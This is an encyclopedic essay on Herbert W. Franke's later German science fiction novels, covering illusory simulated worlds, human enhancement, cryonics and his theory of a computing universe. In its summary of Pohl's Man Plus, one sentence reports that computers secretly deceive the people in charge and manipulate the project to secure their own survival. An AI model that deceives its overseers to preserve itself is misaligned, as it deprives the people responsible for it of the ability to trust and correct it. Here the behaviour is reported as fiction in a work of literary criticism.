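# Herbert W. Franke's later novels on artificial minds, immortality and simulated worlds

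## Franke's background and the novels he published from 1979

Herbert W. Franke (1927–2022) was an Austrian physicist, computer artist and cave researcher who wrote twenty science fiction novels in German. The twelve he published between 1979 and 2007 are about artificial environments that people mistake for reality, methods of altering or preserving human beings, and machines that think or govern. Franke had worked with computers since the 1950s, when very few novelists had seen one.

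### A physicist who made art with machines

Franke took his doctorate at the University of Vienna in 1950 with a dissertation on electron optics, the calculation of the electric and magnetic fields that serve as lenses in instruments such as the electron microscope. He hoped to stay in research and test his ideas about how stalactites record past climates, but so soon after the war the Austrian institutes had no instruments for such work. In 1952 he moved to Germany and joined the advertising department of Siemens, and from 1957 he made his living by writing. He recounted this in an interview with Tepe (2020), *Herbert W. Franke*, and also described how his art began. Siemens let him experiment in its photographic laboratory. A friend built an analogue computer, and Franke displayed its output on an oscilloscope and photographed the glowing trace while moving the camera with the aperture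 open.

Franke made his first digital pictures, a series called *Squares*, in 1967, when the Max Planck Institute for Psychiatry let him use its mainframe. For years afterwards he went from one laboratory to the next looking for computing time. He told Tepe that he was "misusing" the machines for art. At the end of the 1970s he was able to buy an Apple II and program at home. From 1973 to 1997 he taught at the University of Munich, at first cybernetic aesthetics and later computer graphics and computer art.

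Franke called himself a "scientist and cybernetician" in a short self-portrait, *About Myself* (Franke, 1978). Cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s, is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. Its basic idea is the feedback loop. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with a set value and switches the heating on or off, which changes the next reading. Cyberneticists describe the pupil of an eye, or a government reacting to unemployment figures, in much the same terms, and treat whatever travels round the loop as information.

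Applied to art, the approach starts from a limit on how much information a person can take in at a time. Franke and the cyberneticist Helmar Frank argued in 1997 that an artist can get round this limit by nesting several layers of meaning in one work. Each layer has to stay within what a viewer or reader can absorb, but the whole work can hold far more, and the links between the layers add still more. The novelist Dietmar Dath retells this argument in the memorial section of the yearbook *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2023*, edited by Wylutzki and Kettlitz (2023). He applies it to Franke's fiction, where he finds that the prose is very plain and the complications lie in what the story might mean.

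The same section opens with an essay by Hans Esselborn, a literary scholar at Cologne who was a friend of Franke's and co-edits his collected science fiction. Much of the available information about the later novels comes from Esselborn, so the friendship is worth bearing in mind. He traces the dictatorships in the fiction to Franke's youth. Franke was ten when Germany annexed Austria, and he spent the last phase of the Third Reich as a teenager in the labour service and the army. After the war he watched the consumer society of the West German economic miracle replace the dictatorship. Esselborn sees both experiences in the books, where some rulers use surveillance and terror while others keep people quiet with goods and entertainment. The link is plausible, but it is Esselborn's inference. In his self-portrait of 1978, Franke skips those years and explains his work by curiosity about what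 lies beneath the visible surface of things.

### Science fiction as a model

In his 1972 essay "Literatur der technischen Welt" ("Literature of the Technical World"), which Esselborn quotes in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook, Franke described science fiction as a concrete model in which a writer plays through what would happen if people took some measure. He was most interested in conflicts that come from the interaction of technology and society, and therefore in psychological and social effects. Ten years later, in the almanac *Polaris 6*, he called the genre a prime example of "controlled fantasy", imagination that stays connected to reality without being any less fantastic. Esselborn's essay *Literary Pioneer Herbert W. Franke* uses the remark as its motto.

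In his 1978 self-portrait, Franke added the example of a five-metre change in sea level or a two-degree change in temperature. Such figures mean little to most people, but a story can show how they affect one person's fate. Franke thought this mattered because many young people first meet questions about the future in science fiction, and far more people read novels than popular science. In the same paragraph, he doubted whether this educational purpose was really what drove him. He also wrote for the pleasure of a thought experiment and of inventing worlds in other spaces and times.

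Franke dictated his novels into a recorder, usually in summer and in a deckchair, and finished each in a few weeks, his widow, Susanne Päch, recalls in *The story teller*, on the site of the foundation art meets science. He started from a sheet of keywords and names, let new characters turn up as he spoke, and rarely revised. He wanted the language simple so that the reader could see the model underneath, and his characters were more figures in that model than people with an elaborate inner life. When asked to develop the feelings between two of them, he refused because readers could work that out for themselves. Any coldness readers find in the novels is therefore deliberate. The entry *Franke, Herbert W* in the SF Encyclopedia calls his manner "typically speculative and somewhat dry", which seems about right.

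The method is limited because the author of a thought experiment also decides its outcome. A novel can make a consequence conceivable and vivid without making it any more likely. Franke would probably have agreed. According to *"The Orchid Cage" at Springer*, an article by art meets science about one of his early novels, he never saw himself as a prophet, because he believed that real chance exists in the universe and that the future is unpredictable in principle. He offered possible futures for readers to think about and, if they chose, to prevent.

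### The novels before 1979

Franke came to fiction partly by luck. He was editing a German series of mostly American science fiction when a volume went missing, and he filled the gap with very short stories of his own, *Der grüne Komet* ("The Green Comet", 1960). His first novels followed a year later. *Entre dos bloques ideológicos*, by Campoamor Stursberg, summarises the plots of the early novels, which already contain most of the devices that the later books develop. In *Das Gedankennetz* (1961, in English *The Mind Net*) the authorities connect a man to a system that produces artificial experiences in his brain, and they judge his loyalty by his reactions. He escapes with the help of an assistant, but the escape turns out to be another projection, which tests her obedience. In *Der Orchideenkäfig* (1961, in English *The Orchid Cage*) rival teams explore a ruined city on a distant planet.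 They kill one another and reappear, because their bodies there are remote-controlled doubles whose owners never leave their computers at home. In *Der Elfenbeinturm* ("The Ivory Tower", 1965) rebels fight a government of computers and lose, largely because an overcrowded population depends on the machines for all its needs. In *Zone Null* (1970) an expedition enters the territory of a former enemy, where the few inhabitants live idly in a technical paradise that supplies all their wants. In *Ypsilon Minus* (1976), the most exact of these models of society, a state grades its citizens from A down to Y minus, and a clerk who checks the files receives his own. He finds three years missing from it and discovers that he once organised a resistance group.

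In *Literary Pioneer*, Esselborn argues that the situation in the 1960s novels still looks hopeless and characters can only flee, whereas in the 1970s and 1980s loners and groups resist with some chance of success. His account of the 1960s novels fits *Der Elfenbeinturm*, whose surviving rebels leave for space and finally give up their bodies and memories to an alien civilisation. It fits *Die Glasfalle* ("The Glass Trap", 1962) less well. Its hero, a soldier whose commander keeps the troops drugged, cannot bring himself to kill the man and sinks back into addiction, yet the book closes with documents that show the colony breaking out of its rigid order. From early on, Franke used small disturbances that have delayed effects.

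Critics also differ over how dark the books are. Campoamor Stursberg sees Franke as a subtle and often pessimistic moralist who warns against handing one's identity over to machines. Esselborn stresses that the novels offer ways out and that their computers can serve liberation as well as control. Part of the disagreement is about the endings, which Franke liked to leave open.

### The twelve later novels

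The novels from 1979 to 1990 belong to what Esselborn calls Franke's second and most productive phase. The leading literary publisher Suhrkamp released them in its Phantastische Bibliothek, a series edited by Franz Rottensteiner that did much to improve the standing of science fiction in Germany. Esselborn's memorial essay dates this phase "1986 bis 1990", but 1986 must be a misprint for 1976, since the books it lists begin with *Ypsilon Minus*. Interest in the genre fell in the 1990s and Suhrkamp closed the series. Franke published no novel for fourteen years, and then four in quick succession with the paperback publisher dtv.

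| Novel | English gloss | Year | Subject | Account in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sirius Transit* | – | 1979 | A man seeks work with his brother's company, which controls the settlement of an unspoilt planet | Campoamor Stursberg |
| *Schule für Übermenschen* | School for Supermen | 1980 | The hero breaks out of a rigged reality under a dictatorship | Campoamor Stursberg |
| *Tod eines Unsterblichen* | Death of an Immortal | 1982 | A neurologist escorts a frozen scholar to a colony of scientists who are supposed to revive him | Campoamor Stursberg |
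| *Transpluto* | – | 1982 | A crew leaves the solar system and meets phenomena that seem to defy physics | Campoamor Stursberg |
| *Die Kälte des Weltraums* | The Coldness of Space | 1984 | The Nazi era and the Cold War | Wylutzki and Kettlitz |
| *Endzeit* | End Times | 1985 | Humanity languishes in domed cities after an ecological catastrophe | Campoamor Stursberg |
| *Hiobs Stern* | Job's Star | 1988 | Ecological catastrophe and anonymous rulers | Esselborn |
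| *Zentrum der Milchstraße* | Centre of the Milky Way | 1990 | A venture into space raises questions about the laws of nature | Wylutzki and Kettlitz |
| *Sphinx_2* | – | 2004 | An artificial intelligence becomes overpowering | Wylutzki and Kettlitz |
| *Cyber City Süd* | Cyber City South | 2005 | Adventure in a politically and environmentally ruined near future | SF Encyclopedia |
| *Auf der Spur des Engels* | On the Trail of the Angel | 2006 | The effects of new technology in the near future | Wylutzki and Kettlitz |
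| *Flucht zum Mars* | Escape to Mars | 2007 | Eight people fly to Mars as a live television show | Campoamor Stursberg |

*Dea Alba* (1988), which Franke wrote with Michael Weisser, is a novella about contact with an alien intelligence. Suhrkamp sold it with a music cassette that readers were meant to play as they read.

Sources disagree on the publication dates of two of the novels. The SF Encyclopedia dates *Die Kälte des Weltraums* to 1982 and *Auf der Spur des Engels* to 2007, while Esselborn gives 1984 and 2006. Esselborn's dates fit the novels' prizes better. *Die Kälte des Weltraums* won the Deutscher Science Fiction Preis in 1985 and *Auf der Spur des Engels* won the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis in 2007, and both prizes go to works from the previous year.

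Franke won both of the main German science fiction awards, the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis and the Deutscher Science Fiction Preis, for *Die Kälte des Weltraums*. *Endzeit* won the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis in 1986, and *Zentrum der Milchstraße* won the Deutscher Science Fiction Preis in 1991. The European Science Fiction Society made him a Grand Master in 2016 for his work as a whole, and he received a Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis for lifetime achievement in 2017.

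### Editions and translations

By the time Esselborn met him in the 1990s, Franke's novels were out of print, and Suhrkamp would not reissue them. Since 2014 Esselborn and Ulrich Blode have edited a collected edition for the small publisher p.machinery, planned at more than thirty volumes, with a commentary in each. p.machinery published *Transpluto* in September 2022, and by 2023 the edition had reached volume 16 of its main series, plus three special volumes of previously unpublished work. *Die Kälte des Weltraums* (volume 19) and *Sphinx_2* followed in 2024. At the end of 2025, the foundation art meets science reported in *The Foundation Year 2025* that the edition now held every novel, story and radio play Franke had published.

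The edition also contains *Nanox*, an unfinished novel that Franke began in 2013 or 2014. It concerns a worldwide nanotechnology company and a struggle over who will inherit it. Franke wanted to tell parts of the story as comic-style storyboards. In *A Company Wants to Conquer the World with Psychoforming*, the art meets science foundation advertised for graphic designers to draw the one episode he had worked out, and described the book as the last volume for the time being.

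The twelve later novels are in German, and none has appeared in English. *Book Review*, on the blog Science Fiction Ruminations, lists three of the twenty novels in English translation, *The Mind Net*, *The Orchid Cage* and *Zone Null*. All three are early books that American publishers brought out in 1973 and 1974. Springer published a new translation of *The Orchid Cage* in 2024, in a series of fiction for scientifically minded readers. *Ypsilon Minus* and *The Orchid Cage* have been available in Spanish since 1978. *The Edition Herbert W. Franke and Science Fiction Works*, the catalogue page of the foundation art meets science, says that translations of the rest are in progress but gives no titles or dates.

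## How the novels build simulated worlds

The simulated worlds in Franke's novels of the 1960s mostly serve governments. In *Sirius Transit* (1979), a company controls one. In *Transpluto* (1982) and *Zentrum der Milchstraße* (1990), the doubt about what is real extends beyond a person's surroundings to the laws of nature.

### A planet for sale

The people in *Sirius Transit* are tired of an Earth that consists largely of cities and machinery. They long for a newly discovered planet with unpolluted nature, and one company, Sirius Transit, has a monopoly on settling it. The publisher's summary, reprinted by Storytel (2024), places the company in Santa Monica, a city of games, entertainment and illusions. The company's head, Gus Griffin, appears as a hero but is also behind some murky manipulation.

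Gus's younger brother Barry comes to Santa Monica hoping to fulfil old dreams by getting a job opening up the planet. He admires Gus and believes in what he is selling, but Campoamor Stursberg describes how Gus flatly and repeatedly refuses to meet him or give him passage to the planet. Barry keeps trying, gets caught up in an organisation he does not understand, and comes to suspect that the happiness on offer slowly ruins people.

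As far as these accounts show, he first becomes suspicious because of the company's behaviour, not because he notices a flaw in any picture. A business that is opening up a whole planet ought to have work for the owner's brother, or at least a reason for turning him away. If the company's monopoly keeps rivals from flying to the planet, nobody can contradict the advertising, and buyers have to rely on the seller's description of what is there.

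Barry uncovers the secret. Campoamor Stursberg calls the supposed Eden a gateway to perdition, but neither he nor the publisher explains what happens to the settlers. The planet might be an invention, or it might exist but not be what the company promises. The novel still ends badly for Barry, who in both accounts loses his way in a system of perfect illusions and can no longer separate reality from deception.

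Campoamor Stursberg writes that the illusion combines manipulation of the mind with digital projections that simulate a parallel existence. He gives no technical description of either, but the combination helps to explain why Barry cannot get out. Someone with healthy senses who suspects a projection can try to touch it or ask somebody else what they see, but manipulation of the mind affects the person doing the checking. Once Barry knows that the company can do both, he cannot be sure that an ordinary street is real, because a good enough illusion would look the same. He cannot be sure that he has left the illusion either. Franke had already used this idea in *Das Gedankennetz*, where the hero's escape is one more projection.

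Every test a person can carry out ends in another experience, such as reading an instrument or hearing someone's answer. A machine that supplies all of a person's experiences can therefore supply the test's result too. Only a flaw in the machine might reveal the simulation. Barry's only useful evidence is what he collected before he got lost, and even that is questionable because he collected it in a city of illusions.

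### What changes when a company does it

In *Das Gedankennetz*, the state tests the hero's loyalty and intends to operate on him when he fails. BookBeat's blurb describes a desperate struggle against the psychological technology of a state that makes everyone alike. Such a state does not need its victim's consent, and the illusion can be unpleasant as long as it provokes reactions that the examiners can judge.

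A company has to attract people, so its illusion must offer something they already want. In *Sirius Transit* that is clean air and a new start, or at least the hope of them. A prisoner of the state knows who the enemy is, but Barry goes to his brother Gus voluntarily and has to overcome his own wishes before he can suspect anything. Gus resembles the rulers in Esselborn's account who keep people quiet with goods and entertainment. Customers can in principle refuse to buy, but the novel's Earth gives them little reason to stay, and nobody else sells a way to leave.

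The earlier books differ less from the later ones than they seem to, though. Campoamor Stursberg already finds in *Das Gedankennetz* the idea that someone who knows about the deception may still prefer a pleasant fantasy to a dull life. The players in *Der Orchideenkäfig* connect themselves to their machines for sport. Esselborn lists both novels among those in which simulation is mainly a means of dictatorship, and says that it becomes a theme of its own with *Sirius Transit*. The description of simulation as a means of dictatorship suits *Das Gedankennetz* but fits *Der Orchideenkäfig* poorly. The commercial motive, more than the victim's willingness, is probably what was new in 1979.

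### The comparison with Philip K. Dick

Esselborn's memorial essay in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook compares Franke with the American novelist Philip K. Dick, because in both writers illusion and reality become impossible to tell apart. He considers this especially true of *Sirius Transit*, but does not say which of Dick's books he has in mind. The closest in plot may be *The Unteleported Man* (1966), in which forty million people have emigrated by one-way teleporter to a colony that advertisements show as a green utopia. The owner of a ruined spaceship firm decides to make the eighteen-year flight to see the colony for himself, and powerful people try to stop him. Both plots rely on customers being unable to inspect a distant planet before leaving for it. In Dick's novel, however, a ship can still reach the planet to inspect it, though the trip is slow and dangerous.

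Dick's false worlds also tend to contain clues that they are false. In *Time Out of Joint* (1959), a soft-drink stand dissolves in front of the hero and leaves behind a slip of paper with its name on it. In *Ubik* (1969), messages from an employer whom everyone believes dead turn up in absurd places. The characters notice these clues and reason from them. Neither Campoamor Stursberg nor the publisher mentions anything comparable in *Sirius Transit*, and both stress that the illusion is perfect. If they are right, the novel gives Barry no sign from inside the illusion that it is one.

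Franke is stricter than Dick in this respect but more conventional in another, because a company with a secret is behind the illusion, and a determined man can discover that secret. Barry knows what is being done to people, even if he no longer knows what is being done to him. In *Ubik*, the last page undermines much of the explanation that the characters have worked out. Esselborn's comparison therefore suits the end of *Sirius Transit* better than the detective story that leads up to it.

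Esselborn points out that Franke usually keeps the narration close to one confused character but interrupts it with subplots and invented documents that show events from another side. The reader can therefore learn from a document what is real while the hero remains confused. Esselborn also mentions the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, who was working on the problem of artificial reality at the same time as Franke, long before William Gibson's novels of the 1980s made cyberspace popular.

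### *Transpluto* and the failure of physics

*Transpluto* raises the question of whether anyone is deceiving the characters. Bendfeldt (2023) follows the plot closely in *Literatur des Möglichen*, a dissertation on physics and literature. A crew sets out for Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away, expecting to cross empty space. They look for the star bow, a coloured arc of light that the rocket engineer Eugen Sänger had predicted for very fast spacecraft, but see a different arc, which bends and shifts in ways their theory does not allow. Then, still at the edge of the solar system, they find a planet that no astronomer has recorded.

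On the planet, gravity does not depend on mass. Huge shapes keep changing form and colour, and objects from Earth lie about unexplained. The crew suspect a hallucination, but this soon proves wrong. One of them, Verena Balbao, finds a fourth direction in a maze of passages and disappears into it. The physicist Curt Longson follows her and loses his body, and for a while he seems to share other people's minds and see the whole history of the Earth. He longs for something familiar and finds himself back in the maze, while Verena stays behind. A fountain of fire then overtakes Longson and two companions before they can reach their ship. Minutes later the three are on Earth, alive but scattered, with gaps in their memories. The space authorities do not believe them, so the survivors plan a second expedition on their own.

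Bendfeldt reads the novel as depicting the collapse of one scientific picture of the world and the possible beginning of another. In this reading, the wonders are real, but they remain wonders only until science develops new concepts for them. Longson takes much the same view for most of the story, insisting that there must be some way to understand what he sees, though he also wonders whether a human brain can hold everything in an unlimited universe. Laszlo Roth, another member of the crew, later complains that their instruments could measure only what people already knew about. His complaint also applies to Barry Griffin, since a test can reveal only the kind of error that somebody thought to look for.

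The SF Encyclopedia instead describes a mysterious planet that tricks the crew and keeps them from leaving the solar system. Campoamor Stursberg leaves open whether the travellers, who set out to find a place where humanity can be free, act of their own free will or some higher order steers them. The publisher's text at Schweitzer Online describes a puzzle in which Franke keeps replacing one reality with another, in an almost surrealist way, without giving up natural science.

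The objects from Earth and the sudden return home favour the idea of a trick, because strange physics alone would be unlikely to return three people to the right planet. The narrator never casts doubt on the events, however, which supports Bendfeldt's reading. A better-equipped second expedition can learn the planet's laws if they are merely unknown, but if something there is manipulating the travellers, their new instruments may show them only what it wants them to see.

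### A universe that computes

Thirteen years after *Transpluto*, Franke published *Das P-Prinzip* (1995), a non-fiction book whose subtitle means "Laws of Nature in Computing Space". In it he set out his own theory of what underlies the laws of nature, which he called the P principle. According to Esselborn's summary in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook, Franke tries to understand the universe as the product of a parallel computer, in which many processors work at the same time. He credited the basic idea to Konrad Zuse, the German engineer who built one of the first programmable computers. Zuse had suggested that space might consist of many elementary computers. On this view, each small region of space computes its next state from its own present state and those of its neighbours, and the laws of nature are the rule that all the regions follow.

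The British mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, from 1970, is a simple model of such a system. It runs on a grid of squares that are either alive or dead. A live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead square comes to life if exactly three neighbours are alive. All the squares change at once, and the procedure repeats. These two rules produce shapes that travel across the grid, collide and create other shapes, although nobody wrote a rule for moving or colliding. With other rules, the grid soon freezes or turns into noise.

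Franke's principle concerns the region between those extremes. He wrote that the world behaves as if someone had programmed it with certain goals, and that these goals favour the emergence of dynamic and complex systems. He argued that many different forms can arise and affect one another only between order and chaos. He called the goals open and thought they had something to do with art and play. This was a natural idea for someone who had spent decades writing programs that produced pictures he could not foresee.

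The weak point of Franke's principle is the word "goals". Conway had an aim when he chose his rules, after trying others that gave dull results, but the rules themselves contain none. If the universe also follows a simple rule, its complexity may show only that the rule happens to be fruitful. To speak of a goal, Franke needs either somebody who chose the rule or an explanation of how a rule can have a purpose without anyone choosing it. His "as if" avoids the question, which is reasonable caution for a physicist but leaves the most interesting part of the principle closer to metaphor than theory.

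A computed universe differs greatly from the illusion in *Sirius Transit*, although people call both "simulations". Barry has a real body in a real place, but the company gives him false beliefs about where he is and what surrounds him, and somebody gains from his error. If Franke's principle is true, people are themselves part of the computation. A stone is then a pattern in the computing space, but it is still a stone, just as it remained one when physicists found that it consists mostly of empty space between particles. People who discovered this would learn what stones are made of, not that anyone had lied to them about stones.

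The two cases also differ in what an investigator can hope to learn. A universe that always applies the same rule behaves the same way whoever is observing it, so physicists can repeat an experiment and gradually learn the rule, whereas the operator of a deceptive simulation can watch the investigator and change the scenery. Barry could in principle return to the world outside the illusion if he could recognise it. The inhabitants of a computed universe have lost nothing they ever had, and there may be no outside world for them to return to.

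A third possibility, between the other two, is that someone might run a whole universe on a computer and leave its inhabitants unaware of this without meaning to mislead them. Franke came close to this idea when he wrote that computers now let people simulate other conceivable models of the world. The P principle doesn't cover the moral question of whether such an operator would owe the inhabitants the truth.

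### *Zentrum der Milchstraße*

Esselborn finds the P principle in *Zentrum der Milchstraße* and in some of the stories in *Spiegel der Gedanken* ("Mirror of Thoughts"). Both books appeared in 1990, five years before *Das P-Prinzip*, so Franke apparently tried the idea out in fiction before he published it as a theory.

In the publisher's summary of Franke's *Zentrum der Milchstrasse* (2024, collected edition), a corporation named VSE hires the computer scientist Alvin Katz for a special task. He then loses his friends, family, money and positions, until a monk rescues him and takes him to a monastery. His former student Mona goes looking for him and finds the monastery, where nothing is what it seems and a murderer is at large. It is a centre of basic research that could radically change the world and undermine religious faith.

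Bendfeldt explains that this research concerns the smallest building blocks of matter, whereas *Transpluto* deals with an unknown planet. Two of his headings for the novel are "Rational theology" and "The world as simulation", which suggests why Franke chose a monastery. If the world behaves like a program, it is natural to ask whether it has a programmer, and monks already think about who made the world.

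The novel seems to contain both kinds of simulated world, or at least both kinds of uncertainty. Mona has to find out what people in the monastery are hiding. Her problem resembles Barry's, because people can lie to her and one of them is a killer. The researchers there want to find out how nature works, which is closer to Longson's problem. Esselborn counts *Zentrum der Milchstraße* among the later novels in which resistance gives people a chance of liberation. Barry no longer seems to have that chance at the end of *Sirius Transit*.

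## Training, altering and preserving human beings

The company in *Sirius Transit* changes what people perceive and believe, whereas the institute in Franke's next novel, *Schule für Übermenschen* (1980), changes the people themselves. In *Tod eines Unsterblichen* (1982), a famous scholar travels frozen to a distant colony, where the scientists who are supposed to revive him have other interests.

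### The school in the desert

In *Schule für Übermenschen*, the Institute for Advanced Education trains a future elite in the middle of a desert, out of public view. Its name recalls the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Einstein worked, but its methods are closer to those of an army. The publisher's text, reprinted on BookBeat's page for the novel, lists hard physical drill, merciless survival training, simulation and surgery. The goal is to produce people who can work in the deep sea and in space. Most trainees fail, and some never come back from the school. The publisher's sentence about them ends with an ellipsis, which leaves open whether they have died.

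Drill and survival training work with the body a trainee already has. Drill makes movements automatic and obedience habitual, so that trainees do the right thing in an emergency without stopping to think. Survival training puts them in situations that no routine covers. Both also help the institute decide whom to keep.

Simulation lets trainees practise for situations too dangerous to stage, such as a leak in a spacecraft, until they respond correctly. Pilots had trained this way since the 1930s. The drawback is that the instructors decide what the trainees see and hear.

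Surgery differs from the other methods because a trainee who leaves can't unlearn its effects. A body altered for the deep sea may be worse suited to ordinary life and may need care that only the institute can provide. A trainee in that position has little to gain from resigning, even though they are free to do so.

The publisher also quotes a scene in which a man hesitates briefly, then breathes in liquid through his nose until it fills his lungs. The idea has a basis in physiology. A diver has to breathe gas at the pressure of the surrounding water, which increases by about one atmosphere every ten metres. At higher pressure, more gas dissolves in the blood and tissues. Nitrogen then dulls the mind, and if the diver comes up too quickly, the dissolved gas forms bubbles that can cripple or kill. Liquid hardly compresses, so lungs full of oxygen-rich liquid could withstand the pressure without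 taking up all that extra gas. In the 1960s the Dutch physiologist Johannes Kylstra kept mice alive for hours in salt water charged with oxygen under pressure. The Americans Leland Clark and Frank Gollan did the same at normal pressure with fluorocarbons, liquids that hold far more oxygen than water does. Removing carbon dioxide is harder, because the chest has to push a heavy liquid in and out fast enough to carry it away.

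In the quoted passage, the man chooses to breathe in the liquid, against his reflex to avoid drowning. Nobody forces his head under. The exercise therefore tests his obedience, or his trust, as much as it changes how he breathes. How far he has consented depends on what the institute has told him about its purpose.

### What the institute wants

Campoamor Stursberg writes that *Schule für Übermenschen* and *Die Kälte des Weltraums* are both about political dictatorships, and that their protagonists free themselves from a rigged reality and try to fight a digital antagonist. He does not say whether the hero of *Schule für Übermenschen* wins. Esselborn counts the novel among those with a personal ruler, which fits a digital antagonist badly. The ruler may work through a computer, or Campoamor Stursberg's description may suit *Die Kälte des Weltraums* better.

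The institute probably uses its simulators to rig reality, though neither critic describes how the deception works. A pilot in a simulator knows that it is one and can ask to stop. If instructors no longer tell trainees when an exercise begins and ends, the simulator becomes a prison like the one in *Das Gedankennetz*. It also becomes a better test, because people may behave more bravely when they know that a danger is unreal.

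The school's official purpose may be genuine. A dictator may want crews for the deep sea and space, and also find it convenient to have people who bear pain, obey by habit and depend on the state for the upkeep of their bodies. German-speaking readers in 1980 would probably have thought of the Napolas, the boarding schools where the Nazis raised a future elite with drill and tests of courage. The Nazis had also taken over the word "Übermensch" from Friedrich Nietzsche, who meant someone who overcomes the ordinary human condition and creates his own values. A school for such people is close to a contradiction, because its graduates have met somebody else's standard, and this makes Franke's title ironic.

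The American writer Frederik Pohl had published a similar story, *Man Plus*, four years earlier, in 1976. In it, surgeons rebuild the astronaut Roger Torraway so that he can live on Mars without a spacesuit. His new eyes take in more than his brain can process, so a computer selects and interprets what he sees. Surgery and simulation belong together here because whoever programs a machine between the senses and the brain can also falsify what a person sees. At the end, the novel reveals that computers have deceived the people in charge and manipulated the whole project to secure their own survival. The alteration still succeeds, and Torraway is at home on Mars, so a reader can distrust the people in charge without condemning the alteration itself.

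*Schule für Übermenschen* seems to allow the same distinction. Its hero rebels against whoever controls his reality, and neither critic reports that he rejects his training or wants his old body back. The publisher's text also leaves open whether human evolution has reached its limit or people can still adapt to hostile places. It would help to know whether the hero fights back with abilities the school gave him, which would mean that the institute had equipped its own opponent. On the available evidence, Franke's main target is the power behind the school rather than enhancement, but one sentence of plot summary is weak evidence.

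### The frozen scholar

In *Tod eines Unsterblichen*, the neurologist Arvid takes the body of an eminent scholar to Nathan 4, a planet where scientists live in complete isolation. They are to revive the man and cure him of a serious illness.

The plan resembles cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope that future medicine will revive them. The American physics teacher Robert Ettinger popularized the idea with *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). Cold slows the chemical reactions on which both life and decay depend, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, about minus 196 degrees Celsius, they practically stop. But ice damages cells. It usually forms between them first and draws water out, so that they shrink and the salts inside become more concentrated. If cooling is fast, ice also forms inside the cells and can destroy them. Substances such as glycerol reduce the damage, and by 1982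 laboratories routinely froze and thawed living sperm this way, but nobody had done it with a human being. Anyone who tried would have to repair the ice damage, restart the body and then treat the original disease.

Ettinger presented freezing as a reasonable bet because a frozen person has some chance of living again, while a buried one has none. The bet succeeds only if people in the future are both able and willing to revive the patient. Franke's plot depends on whether they are willing, though most objections to freezing concern whether they will be able.

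The ship lands in the wrong place, and an army drafts Arvid as a soldier. Nobody asks what has become of the scholar. Arvid uses his wits to escape the military camp and reaches the scientists, but they are busy developing methods for manipulating people and have no interest in the patient. An underground organisation then tells him there is no way back to Earth, and Campoamor Stursberg concludes that the supposed home of scientific progress is a kind of penitentiary for an elite.

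The scholar is the most dependent character in these novels, because he has handed every later decision about his life to whoever looks after the freezer. The trainee in the desert can at least hesitate before he breathes in, and Arvid can run away, but the frozen scholar cannot even know that his doctors have lost interest.

Franke knew something about the colony's field of research, having written a popular book on advertising and the shaping of opinion in the 1960s, *Der manipulierte Mensch* ("Manipulated Man"), which the historian of technology Ralf Bülow mentions in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook. The school in the desert adapts people to hostile places and Nathan 4 works on adapting them to a government, but both probably need much of the same knowledge. A scientist who can suppress panic in a diver has learned something about suppressing panic, and perhaps anger, in a citizen.

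Campoamor Stursberg finds both optimism and fatalism at the end of the novel, and a hint that a future development may reverse the situation. Esselborn is more hopeful and cites the novel as an example of resistance that offers a chance of liberation. The two readings are compatible because Esselborn claims only that liberation is possible.

### Who is immortal?

Campoamor Stursberg calls the title disconcerting because the novel gives no wholly convincing explanation for it. He does not say in his summary whether the scholar ever wakes or finally dies, and the meaning of the title depends a good deal on that.

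Freezing alone doesn't explain the title well. The illness cannot kill the scholar while he stays cold, but he isn't living either, and "immortal" would be an odd word for a patient on his way to treatment. Lasting fame is a better explanation. German and English speakers call great thinkers immortal, and the French use the word for the forty members of the Académie française. This reading makes the title bitter. A man whose name ought to outlive him arrives among fellow scientists, the people most likely to know his work, but would die of neglect because they leave him in the freezer.

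*Eines Unsterblichen* sounds like one person, most obviously the scholar. He is probably called immortal because of both his fame and his frozen state, which give him the prospect of a future that other people can withhold. The word might also refer to the government of Earth, which Campoamor Stursberg describes as static and despotic. A regime with total control over its subjects' minds could hope to last for ever, and the reversal hinted at in the ending would be its death.

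Campoamor Stursberg's second objection seems weaker. He can see why a despotic government might banish soldiers, but not why it would banish scientists who are developing the techniques of control it needs. But the ability to control minds makes these scientists dangerous to a ruler as well as useful. Stalin's Soviet Union kept some of its best engineers, including the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and the later rocket designer Sergei Korolev, in prison laboratories called *sharashkas*, where they worked on weapons for the state that had arrested them. A planet from which nobody returns would work even better, because the scientists could send their results to Earth by radio but could not leave.

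It remains unclear why anyone sent the scholar there. If the authorities on Earth knew what Nathan 4 was, the promise of a cure may have been a polite way of getting rid of him, and perhaps of Arvid too. Campoamor Stursberg does not go that far, but this would explain the colony's indifference, since nobody there would have been expecting a patient.

### The kyborg

Ten years before *Schule für Übermenschen*, Franke wrote nonfiction articles about altering living beings for space. The word "cyborg", short for cybernetic organism, comes from the scientist Manfred Clynes and the psychiatrist Nathan Kline, who argued in 1960 that adapting astronauts' bodies to space made more sense than carrying an earthly environment along. In one of their examples, a sensor would measure radiation and an implanted pump would release a protective drug when the level rose. This feedback loop, like a thermostat's,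 would run without the astronaut's attention and leave the mind free for other things.

German writers spelled "cyborg" as "Kyborg". In 1970 Franke contributed an article on cyborgs to a book in which scientists discussed Erich von Däniken, the Swiss author who claimed that extraterrestrial astronauts had visited ancient peoples. Susanne Päch describes this in *Herbert W. Franke's Space Cyborg*, on the Art Meets Science site. The magazines *Quick* and *hobby* also printed articles by him that year, and a Hungarian anthology included his essay *Kiborgok az űrutazásban* ("Cyborgs in Space Travel") in 1974, according to the bibliography Author Wars. An American wrote to ask whether Franke's kyborg was for sale.

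Franke began with the old view that thinking distinguishes human beings. He described thinking as a creative and purposeful way of solving problems, and pointed out that computers already did much complicated thinking. Once thinking no longer separates people from machines, it is easier to imagine combining human and technical parts. Such beings could cope far better than people with the distances and conditions of space. Franke concluded that any visitors from another world would probably be robots, converted creatures or kyborgs, and would not look like the inhabitants of their home planet. This conclusion is a problem for Däniken, who pointed to human-looking figures in helmets in ancient pictures.

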